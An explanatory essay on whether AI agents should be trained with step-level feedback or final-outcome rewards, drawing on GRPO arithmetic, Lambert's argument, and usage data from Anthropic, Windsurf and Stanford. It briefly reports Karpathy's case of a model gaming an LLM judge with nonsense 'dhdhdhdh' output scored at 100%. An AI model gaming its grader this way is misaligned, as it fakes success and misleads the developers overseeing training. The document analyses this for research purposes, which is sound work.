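# Step-level feedback in training AI agents, and how people use models at work

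## The argument from how people use models

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking repeated actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a program, and reading the result of each. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm changes the model so that it does more of what scored well. Some developers grade only the finished result, while others also give feedback on single actions or partial work.

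One argument for step-level feedback starts from how people use agents. If people check and correct a model's intermediate steps as it works, then training should include supervision at those steps too. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made this argument in one sentence in 2025, in a comment under one of his own essays. It is easy to confuse with an older, more technical argument about long tasks, and distinguishing the two requires some technical concepts.

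### Runs, steps and rewards

A run, also called a trajectory, rollout or episode, is one complete attempt at a task, from the request to the end. A step is one action of the agent together with the reasoning that leads to it. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from a person, often many steps. Usage is loose, though, and *Self-Credit* (2026) counts every exchange with the environment as a turn. It gives a typical formal set-up, in which the agent receives a query, then repeatedly writes out some reasoning, takes an action and receives an observation. The agent's state consists of the query and the record of everything so far. At the end the agent gives a final answer, and the whole run earns a reward of 1 or 0 depending on that answer.

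That single number is an outcome reward. Step-level feedback is any score, correction or comment attached to a point inside the run, whether it comes from a person, a program or a trained model. A trained model that gives this feedback is called a process reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines it as a reward model that scores every step in a chain of reasoning, typically with −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct one. Lambert cautions that the label marks whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right, so its training data doesn't record reasoning errors in runs that reached the right answer.

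Most of the training methods in use share one update rule, the policy gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η for a small learning rate, and π for the probability that the model gives to action *a* in state *s*. The gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The advantage *A* measures how much better the action did than expected. It scales the change, so the action becomes more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative.

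So a great deal depends on where *A* comes from. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gets it by comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of run *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

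Every step of run *i* gets this same number.

Suppose two of eight runs succeed, and each run has twelve steps. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (*OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on how the standard deviation is computed; dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Every step gets its run's advantage, so twenty-four steps get +1.73 and seventy-two get −0.58. If an agent in a successful run spent steps four to seven on a wrong theory of the bug, then backed out and fixed it, those four steps still get +1.73. If a failed run went perfectly until step eleven, its ten good steps get −0.58.

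Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained about this in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called it "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long stretch of work yields one number at the end, and the algorithm applies that number to every earlier step, including the wrong turns.

The noise partly cancels. Suppose the same detour appears in one of the two successes and three of the six failures. The pushes on it sum to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero to within rounding, so training does not make the detour more or less likely. This is because it was equally common among successes and failures. If it appears in one success and five failures, the sum is about −1.2 and the detour becomes less likely. Given enough comparable runs, outcome rewards can therefore distinguish good steps from bad ones. But comparable runs are hard to get, because agents encounter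 different files, pages and error messages, and the same step in the same state may never recur.

Credit assignment means working out which steps caused a success or failure. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the subject, Zhang (2026) puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 exchanges with the environment. Runs in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 exchanges and 131,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Zhang notes that a single wrong tool call near the start of such a run draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

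### How success thins with length

Successes also become rare as runs get longer. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, a run of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p* to the power *t*. At 90% per step, 28% of twelve-step runs succeed, and about 0.5% of fifty-step runs do.

When all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts. This happens in about 7% of groups with twelve-step runs and about 96% with fifty-step runs.

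The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that steps are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states these assumptions openly, then tests real models on a deliberately dull task, looking up numbers in a dictionary and keeping a running sum. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

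Data on more realistic work point the other way. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explained results on a set of research-engineering tasks by assuming a constant rate of failure for each minute a human would need. Ord gave up that assumption in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change over time. The rate fell as the task went on for every AI model. The curve's shape parameter, which would be 1 if the rate were constant, clusters around 0.6 for the agents.

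Applying that to steps only illustrates the scale, since Ord measures task length in minutes of human time. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each step has a 50% chance of getting through between six and seven steps without an error. With the same midpoint and Hamilton's 0.6, the agent completes roughly 10% of fifty-step runs instead of 0.5%, which is still low but enough to learn from.

By the same arithmetic, long runs succeed more often as the agent improves. At 99% reliability per step, about 60% of fifty-step runs succeed, so outcome rewards are plentiful again. Success is scarce on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit rises as models improve.

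### Lambert's essay and the comment under it

Lambert discussed very long runs in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*. The essay appears to date from June 2025, since in a comment below it he mentions a post by the research firm SemiAnalysis, most likely Dylan Patel and AJ's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, published on 8 June 2025.

Lambert wrote that training on mathematics or code at that time involved 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer. The tasks people hoped to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million, with many model calls and exchanges with an environment in a single run. He doubted that end-to-end training, which rewards the result of the whole run, would simply carry over. When rewards are that sparse, the optimiser can change a lot of intermediate behaviour without anyone easily noticing. Hard problems also take many attempts, and nobody can run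 a laboratory experiment thousands of times in parallel as they can a coding exercise. Lambert compared the prospect with complex robotics, where end-to-end reinforcement learning is not the leading method, and placed himself "slightly on the side of pessimism".

Lambert's main example was Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report. OpenAI had said that it used the methods behind its o1 reasoning model to train Deep Research on real-world tasks that required a browser and Python. Lambert took this to mean that training had made the model more reliable at the individual tasks within a long run, and that its long-range behaviour came from prompting and more running time.

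The announcement Lambert was quoting is evidence against that reading. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) attributes the product to "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks", through which the model learned to plan and carry out a multi-step search. According to the product's system card, a grading model compared responses with known answers or rubrics. Members of the team made the general case for training agents on the task itself in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. The announcement does not give the length of the training runs, so Lambert may still be right that the longest behaviour came from elsewhere. But he had used Deep Research as a reason for doubt, and OpenAI's account makes it look like a success for outcome rewards on fairly long runs.

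Lambert also conceded that simpler methods had won out over step-level feedback before, in mathematics and code. He recalled that process reward models had looked like the most promising approach there. He left open whether the simpler methods would work at all on much longer tasks.

A reader commenting on the Interconnects essay asked whether laboratories track the coherence of a model's reasoning over such long runs, or whether they break tasks up because they cannot. Lambert answered that he did not know exactly what they were doing, but predicted that intermediate supervision would "necessarily" increase because "human use of the model will go through intermediate parts in other scenarios". He added "We'll see though" and admitted that the comment "didn't make the most sense as I wrote it".

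### The comment as an argument

It would be unfair to hold Lambert to a sentence he half withdrew while typing it. The thought is worth a proper statement all the same, and it seems to need three premises:

1. People use models through intermediate points. They read partial work, correct it, change the request, take over and hand back.
2. Developers should train a model in the situations it will meet in use.
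3. Outcome rewards do not teach good behaviour at those points.

If all three hold, developers have reason to add supervision at the intermediate points.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that records of real sessions can test. Lambert's phrase "in other scenarios" probably matters here, because he seems to have meant that a model which runs alone for hours must also serve people who watch and interrupt it. Premise 2 is ordinary good practice in machine learning, but "necessarily" is too strong, because models do carry skills over to situations they never trained in.

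Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt. A developer can put a real or scripted interruption into the middle of a run and still grade only the end. An agent that takes a useful correction will tend to succeed more often than one that ignores it, so training on the outcome reward will teach agents to use corrections. But a grade on the result misses things that matter to the user and don't show in the finished work. An agent may rewrite forty files when the user wanted to look at the first one before it went on, or describe its progress so badly that nobody could tell whether to stop it, and still produce code that passes every test. Premise 3 therefore seems true of the experience of working with an agent, but doubtful for the agent's ability to use a correction.

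"Intermediate supervision" is also ambiguous. It can mean feedback on an intermediate step. When the agent fixes a bug in twelve steps, for example, a developer could have step five scored on whether a previously failing test now passes, or on whether a grading model rates the edit as sensible. These scores let the advantage in the update rule differ from step to step, and no person has to provide them.

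Alternatively, the developer could start the run at step six, with half-edited files and a new request, and grade only the result. The agent then gets practice at picking up work partway through, and every step in the run can still have the same advantage.

A third possibility is feedback that resembles a person's, such as "wrong file", an edit undone without comment, or an irritated follow-up question. The reward then measures more than correctness, since users also respond to pace and clarity. This feedback can come at the end of a session as well as in the middle. It is expensive to collect. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses the reactions of its actual users, and other developers have a language model play the user.

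Lambert's wording fits any of these, but his reason does not support them equally. The fact that people step in midway is a direct reason to start training from half-finished work, and a fair reason to want feedback like theirs. It gives little support for scoring single steps, because a program that checks whether line four of a proof follows from line three does not reproduce a situation in which people use a model.

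The usual case for scoring single steps is based on credit assignment. A long run returns one number, which gives little information about which steps earned it, so the steps should be scored too. This reasoning would hold even if no person ever looked at the steps. An agent that works overnight and reports only in the morning has the full credit-assignment problem, but the argument from use doesn't apply to its training. On the other hand, a user may well interrupt a three-step job, where it is fairly easy to sort good steps from bad. Karpathy's complaint doesn't mention users. Neither does the motivation for *TRACE* (2026), a method for giving agents credit below the level of the whole run, which starts from the delay of the reward. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 under a formulation that includes only the agent, its environment and a final success or failure.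 All this work is evidence that researchers take the credit problem seriously, but it doesn't support Lambert's point.

The two arguments also weaken under different conditions. More reliable agents produce more successes to learn from, which eases part of the difficulty with outcome rewards, and cheaper computation allows more runs to average out the noise. Neither change affects the argument from use as long as people keep stepping in. If they stop, that argument no longer holds, but the credit problem on hard tasks remains.

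Both arguments can lead to scoring single steps, but Karpathy said in the same interview that partial credit is hard to assign automatically, while a final answer is simple to check. Laboratories try using language models as judges, but the model being trained finds outputs that fool the judge. Karpathy recalled a case in which the reward suddenly jumped to perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on such text and scored it at 100%.

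### Windsurf's SWE-1

Windsurf, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent named Cascade, had given a developer's version of the argument a few weeks before Lambert's comment, when it released the SWE-1 family of models in May 2025. The announcement, *SWE-1*, is now on the site of Cognition, which later acquired Windsurf. SWE-1.5 followed that October (Willison, 2025, *Introducing SWE-1.5*).

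Windsurf argued that even the best coding models were still trained mainly on whether the final code compiles and passes a unit test, while real software work moves through incomplete states and across an editor, a terminal and a browser. It responded with a "shared timeline", which records what the user and the agent each do, and a training recipe that "encapsulates incomplete states, long-running tasks, and multiple surfaces". InfoQ (2025) reported that Windsurf trained the models on user interactions from its editor. Windsurf's announcement is vaguer, crediting the editor with showing which steps models complete with and without a user's intervention and calling SWE-1 "built and overfit" to the ways people use Cascade. It does not describe the reward or explain how incomplete states entered the training.

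Only one of Windsurf's tests clearly uses the half-finished start. Its conversational benchmark begins in the middle of a session, with a task partly done, and measures how well the agent handles the user's next request. The score, from 0 to 10, combines judges' ratings of helpfulness, efficiency and correctness with a measure of whether the agent edited the right files. A companion benchmark starts at the beginning of a conversation and uses unit tests and a judge. Windsurf reported that SWE-1 came close to the leading models on these tests but fell short of the very best. It also reported strong results in a blind trial on its own users, which counted measures such as the lines of code that people accepted and kept. The scores cannot show how much the incomplete states contributed, because Windsurf offered no comparison with the same model trained on complete tasks alone.

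The announcement supports premises 1 and 2 as testimony from a company that watched its many users intervene and decided to train for it. It fits premise 3 less well. Windsurf observed that existing models, which by its own description had trained mostly on final tests, did very well in Cascade when a user actively guided them and significantly worse the longer they worked alone. The comparison is loose because guidance makes any task easier, but it gives no sign that outcome training had left models unable to work with a person midway. Windsurf also expected the need for user intervention to be temporary. It justified the conversational benchmark "as long as models are imperfect", and presented hand-offs between user and agent as the right form of work for an intermediate period.

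## What records of real sessions show

Windsurf was reporting its impression of its own users. Larger counts have appeared since, mostly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and from a group at Stanford University. They confirm that people step in while an agent is working. They also suggest that when people do, they usually judge something larger than the single step that a process reward model scores.

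### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. Anthropic had a model read each session, list the meaningful decisions, and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. The model also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

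A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions, occasionally more than a hundred. The agent therefore takes roughly forty steps in a session, while the user writes to it only about four times. Even users who dictate how the work gets done seem to give instructions for several actions at once. Claude still took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, compared with about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

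Experts let the agent do more per instruction than novices do. Anthropic used its model to rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, and a typical prompt led to about five actions in novice sessions and twelve in expert ones. Much of that gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the Claude model, each additional level of expertise was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

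Experts also did better in sessions that hit trouble, such as a failed test or a frustrated user. Among these sessions, 15% of those run by experts ended in success backed by hard evidence like passing tests, compared with 4% of those run by novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while other users abandoned 5 to 7%. Anthropic concludes that expertise is valuable partly because it helps people steer the agent. If so, people's interventions affect the result, but the evidence is partly circular. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so steering well makes a user look more expert.

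Anthropic was studying its own product and used a Claude model to read the sessions. The company checked some of the labels against automatic logs, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did show code changes. The logs don't record whose idea something was, so this check can't confirm the 70% and 20% figures. Those figures also depend on how finely the model divides a session into decisions. They are probably good enough to show that people keep most of the planning and hand over most of the execution, but I would not rely on them for more than that.

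### Approving less and interrupting more

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could choose to approve every action automatically. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

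The two habits fit together because they are alternative ways of supervising. If the agent is about to install the wrong package, a user who gets a permission request can refuse while the agent waits, so there is nothing to interrupt. A user who has turned the requests off has to notice the command and stop the agent. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. It also acknowledges that they may bring harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The comparison is also partly between different people. The approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February was averaging about five a day.

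A developer who counted every interruption against the agent's last step would be wrong in many cases. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help, in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5%, the user had changed their requirements.

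Permission requests look like a better source of step labels because the person sees one proposed action and answers yes or no, which is nearly the form of judgement that a process reward model learns from. These labels are less reliable when people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. That article reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would accept them too.

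The August announcement describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

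The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also using the result to justify replacing permission requests with an automated check. Willison (2026), an independent developer who follows these tools closely, accepts that fatigue is real but asks for more outside confirmation of the company's claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

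By a rough calculation, such approvals would add little information as training labels. If one command in a hundred is bad, and users refuse 13.6% of the bad ones and approve 97% of all commands, the chance that an approved command is bad is 0.01 × 0.864/0.97, or about 0.9%, compared with 1% before review.

Users reject plans more often than routine commands. Claude Code can write out what it intends to do and wait for approval before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. A plan contains more choices that a person might dislike than a routine command does, so the two rejection rates don't measure attention alone. Still, people would be unlikely to reject so many plans without reading them.

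### Objections after the turn

The Stanford dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), comes from outside Anthropic. It contains sessions from programmers who had installed a logging tool from Entire.io and chose to publish the logs alongside their code. The researchers first released it in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, with 229,000 prompts to eight widely used coding agents. Claude Code accounts for about 69% of the collection.

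The researchers separate interruptions, which stop the agent in the middle of a turn, from pushback, which comes in the user's next message. They distinguish three kinds of pushback:

- A correction supplies missing information or redirects the approach. In one session the user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked.
- A rejection refuses or undoes the work. One user reverted changes that the agent had already committed and asked for a completely different approach.
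- A failure report tells the agent that its output is broken or wrong. One agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still failing.

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted about 4.5% of turns, a combined 50.2%. They objected to finished turns about ten times as often as they stopped a turn midway.

The definition of pushback is broad enough that a user who merely adds a forgotten detail may count as correcting the agent. An objection also does not mean that the session failed. A model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. The most common type of user, which Baumann and colleagues call the expert nitpicker, keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the details of the work. These users normally get things done by going back and forth over partial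 results.

Even the interruptions are often about plans. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan and ask to start work, though this action makes up only 0.1% of all actions in the data. At that point the user is redirecting the agent before it has changed any code.

The two datasets differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In SWE-chat, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues found the discrepancy surprising. Their example of a clarification is a call to a special question tool, so their count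 may miss questions the agent asks in ordinary prose at the end of a turn. The difference matters for training because an answer to a question gives the agent human input during the task, at a point the agent chose.

On most other measures, the two datasets roughly agree. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat and 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, and about one turn in a thousand ran past 55 minutes in SWE-chat and 45 minutes in Anthropic's data. This agreement gives some reassurance about Anthropic's figures on its own product. But SWE-chat's users are early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The data also leaves out sessions in which the user discarded everything the agent did. Models also labelled the SWE-chat sessions, and although the researchers tested them against human annotators, they warn readers not to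 take the labels at face value.

### Working beside a web agent

Programmers aren't typical users, and code is easier to test than most work. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied 20 people using an agent that browses the web. Each participant did ten standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choosing, for a total of 400 runs. They could pause the agent at any step, act themselves and hand control back.

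The paper reports 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, which would make 35% of all steps human. But its averages of 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 per free-choice task imply about 500 human steps across 400 runs, or about 16% of the total. Either way, people took over single steps much more readily than one would expect from the coding data.

They gave three main kinds of reason:

- The agent had made a mistake or got stuck. It might click the wrong element, apply a filter too early, or repeat a useless action until the user broke the loop.
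- The agent was departing from what the user wanted. Sometimes it ignored a stated limit such as a price. Sometimes the user had never stated the preference, and participants noticed that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent's intermediate choices.
- The page was too hard for the agent, for example because of a captcha or an awkward drop-down menu. Some users also took over in advance to prevent a mistake they had seen before.

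The toothpaste case is good evidence for premise 3. The user discovered a preference by watching the work, and a grader that has only the original request can't check a preference the request left out.

Guo and colleagues then grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how much they did, when they did it, and whether they gave control back. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the job themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and traded control with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short interventions earlier in the task and consistently handed control back. The researchers set the clustering algorithm to find four groups, and with twenty participants, the groups averaged five people each, so the groups are better read as descriptions of the participants than as established types of user.

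Predicting when a person would step in also proved hard. The researchers left out the hands-off group, who never intervened in the data, and trained models on the rest. A rule that always predicts no intervention was right on 85.3% of the test steps. Their best model was right equally often, although it did find some of the interventions. These predictions are therefore a weak basis for choosing when to interrupt an agent, whether in tests or in training on simulated interruptions.

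People may pay more attention to a web agent's steps because the steps are easier to judge. A web task took only seven to nine steps, and anyone can see that a click has opened the wrong page. The interface also encouraged people to intervene. A coding agent runs dozens of file reads, searches and commands that mean little individually, and the user can check the result more easily than each step.

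### The step a person judges and the step a reward model scores

Records of coding sessions allow a rough comparison of how often people object at different points. The rows count different things, so only large differences between them mean much.

| What the person is judging | How often they object | What the objection covers |
|---|---|---|
| A plan, before work starts | 39% of plans rejected (Anthropic, August 2026) | The whole course of work ahead |
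| A finished turn | Pushback after about 46% of prompts (Baumann and colleagues) | Often several actions at once |
| A turn in progress | 5 to 9% of turns interrupted (Anthropic, February 2026); about 4.5% (Baumann and colleagues) | The work so far, or its direction |
| A single command | 3% of permission requests refused (Anthropic, August 2026) | One step |

A process reward model works at the level of the last row and would give about forty scores for a forty-step session. People concentrate on the first two rows, where feedback has different properties.

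A user's objection to a turn leaves much of the credit problem unsolved. If the user says "It's still broken" after ten actions, the objection doesn't identify which action was at fault. If the training algorithm applies the user's verdict to the whole turn, it is using an outcome reward for a short run. This is still a real gain, because a session then yields four rewards instead of one.

A reward model could score a proposed plan like any other step in the log. But the user is judging work that hasn't happened yet, and may reject the plan because it would fail or because they want something else. A scale from incorrect to correct can't represent the second reason, so a developer who trained on rejected plans as if they were errors would teach the agent that some sound plans were wrong.

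Users raise no objection to about half of all turns, but the logs alone can't show whether they were satisfied, missed a fault, or noticed one but didn't think it worth a message. The experiment with the dangerous command suggests that inattention can explain a lot of silence, at least for single commands.

This evidence doesn't contradict Lambert's remark, since plans and turns are also intermediate parts of a task, but it limits which kind of training the remark can support. A developer could reasonably start training runs from a rejected plan or an unhappy reply, or reward the agent for turns that users accept. The way people work gives much less reason to score every command, because users of coding agents pay the least attention to single commands.

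### Longer turns and unattended work

Windsurf expected the need for user intervention to be temporary, and some of the data support this. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, although it has declined somewhat since mid-January. The median hardly changed, which Anthropic thinks may be because the number of new users, who give the agent less freedom, is growing fast.

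Anthropic's own staff have gone further in letting the model work without intervention. Anthropic (2025) compared 200,000 of their Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. On average, the longest unbroken chain of actions in a transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. From August to December, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Although these staff build the model and have early access to it, more than half of the 132 who answered a survey in August said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, and staff consistently kept high-level thinking and design decisions for themselves.

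The June study has a more basic limitation as a test of premise 1, which is that it covers only interactive sessions. It leaves out automated runs, where nobody is there to answer, and Anthropic calls such use "a substantial share of activity". The figures of four turns and 70% of planning decisions therefore describe people who had chosen to take part, and can't be used to estimate how much of all agent work involves a person partway through.

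The February study gives a partial answer, using data from software that other companies build on Claude. Some form of human involvement appeared in 73% of the agents' actions overall, but the share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. If the pattern is right, people are involved less often in complex tasks, where the credit problem is likely to be worst.

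Product changes are adding to this trend. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic began making an automated check, rather than a request to the user, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Vorwerck (2026) reports in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase probably comes from removing the permission requests. People were approving nearly all of them, so the loss of human judgement is likely far smaller than the figure suggests.

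Vorwerck's customer stories describe unattended work, though a vendor naturally picks favourable ones. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes for him to review. His team uses overnight runs to improve its driving software's evaluation scores, a task where the agent can measure its own progress. By contrast, an engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, still checks every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure.

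If these cases are typical, people leave the agent alone mainly on tasks where a measurable result already exists. Outcome rewards are also easiest to use on those tasks, so a developer loses least there from having no human feedback during the run. The tasks people stay to watch are more often ones where a mistake would have serious consequences or the goal is partly a matter of preference.

Users who stay in the session have not become less critical as agents write more of the code. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over half in recent months, but users pushed back at about the same rate in those sessions as in the ones where they wrote code themselves. Agents may, however, do more work between one reaction and the next, and Cursor expects user feedback to become rarer as agents take on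 longer tasks. An engineer who rejects the result of a seven-hour run may be judging hundreds of steps at once, which for training purposes is hardly different from an outcome reward.

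## Step labels in mathematics and the return to final-answer rewards

Much of the research on step labels comes from mathematics, where a step is one line of a written solution and a program can usually check the final answer. From 2022 to 2024, step labels looked like the better method. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model that it had trained mainly on final answers, without step labels. Lambert's essay covers both developments, and people on either side of the argument about agents can cite one of them in support.

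### Two experiments with human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. The researchers measured how often a model got the final answer wrong, and they had people look for wrong steps in solutions with the right answer. Checking only the answer would miss a mistake such as adding 2 and 2 where the problem calls for multiplying them, since both give 4.

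Some models learned from final answers. Given five worked examples, each wrote 96 solutions to every training problem and trained on the ones that reached the right answer. Other models learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. Uesato and colleagues count this as step-level feedback because the model learns to copy every line. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions and picked one by majority vote or with a reward model.

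| What the model learned from | How it picked a solution | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
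| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Step-level feedback had little effect on the final answers but greatly improved the reasoning. When an outcome reward model selected the solution, the rate of flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 4.4%.

The model in the last row never trained on human-written steps, yet its reasoning was nearly as sound. It learned from an outcome reward model's scores instead of a direct check on the answer. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the outcome model's scores agreed better with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. They warn that this may be specific to the dataset. One plausible explanation is that bad reasoning rarely produces the right whole number, so checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right.

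The reasoning figures are also imprecise because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would fall to 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 22.8% if one rater were enough.

OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The company hired people to rate each line of model-written solutions to problems from the MATH dataset as positive, neutral or negative. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution to compare against.

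The labelers mostly saw solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly, since each of these had to contain a mistake the model had missed. They stopped labeling each solution at its first incorrect step. Their labels therefore gave no more information than an answer check when the solution was correct, and added only the location of the first mistake when it was wrong.

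Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by multiplying the probabilities the process model gave to each line being correct. Ten lines at 0.98 each give 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.3, the product falls to 0.25, so a single doubtful line can greatly lower a solution's rank.

For the main test, a model derived from GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each method chose one solution per problem. The process reward model chose a correct one for 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The process model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The lead also held on recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, where the process model scored 72.9% overall, the outcome model 63.8%, and majority voting 61.3%.

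The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the comparison wasn't clean. Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner one with small models, using their large process model in place of the human labellers so that both kinds of feedback covered the same solutions. Step labels again gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think DeepMind saw so little difference in final answers because it had collected few step labels, about 10,000 by Uesato and colleagues' count.

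Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote those solutions. A reward model can be good at picking the best of 1,860 solutions from a model that wasn't trained on its scores and still fail as a training reward, because training pushes the model towards whatever the reward model scores too highly.

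### Labels without people

Labelling steps by hand is slow and expensive, particularly for hard problems. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) automated the labelling. They defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they had a model continue the solution from that point eight times and checked the final answers.

Suppose six of eight continuations succeed from the point just before a line, but only two of eight from the point just after it. The line lowers the estimated chance of success from 0.75 to 0.25. The difference, −0.5, estimates the line's advantage.

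Math-Shepherd bases its labels only on the continuations after a line, not on this difference. Its "soft" label is the success rate after the line, here 0.25. Its "hard" label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so this line gets a 1 even though it cut the chance of success by two thirds. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because they were easier to use with standard software, and conceded that their definition of quality adds some noise.

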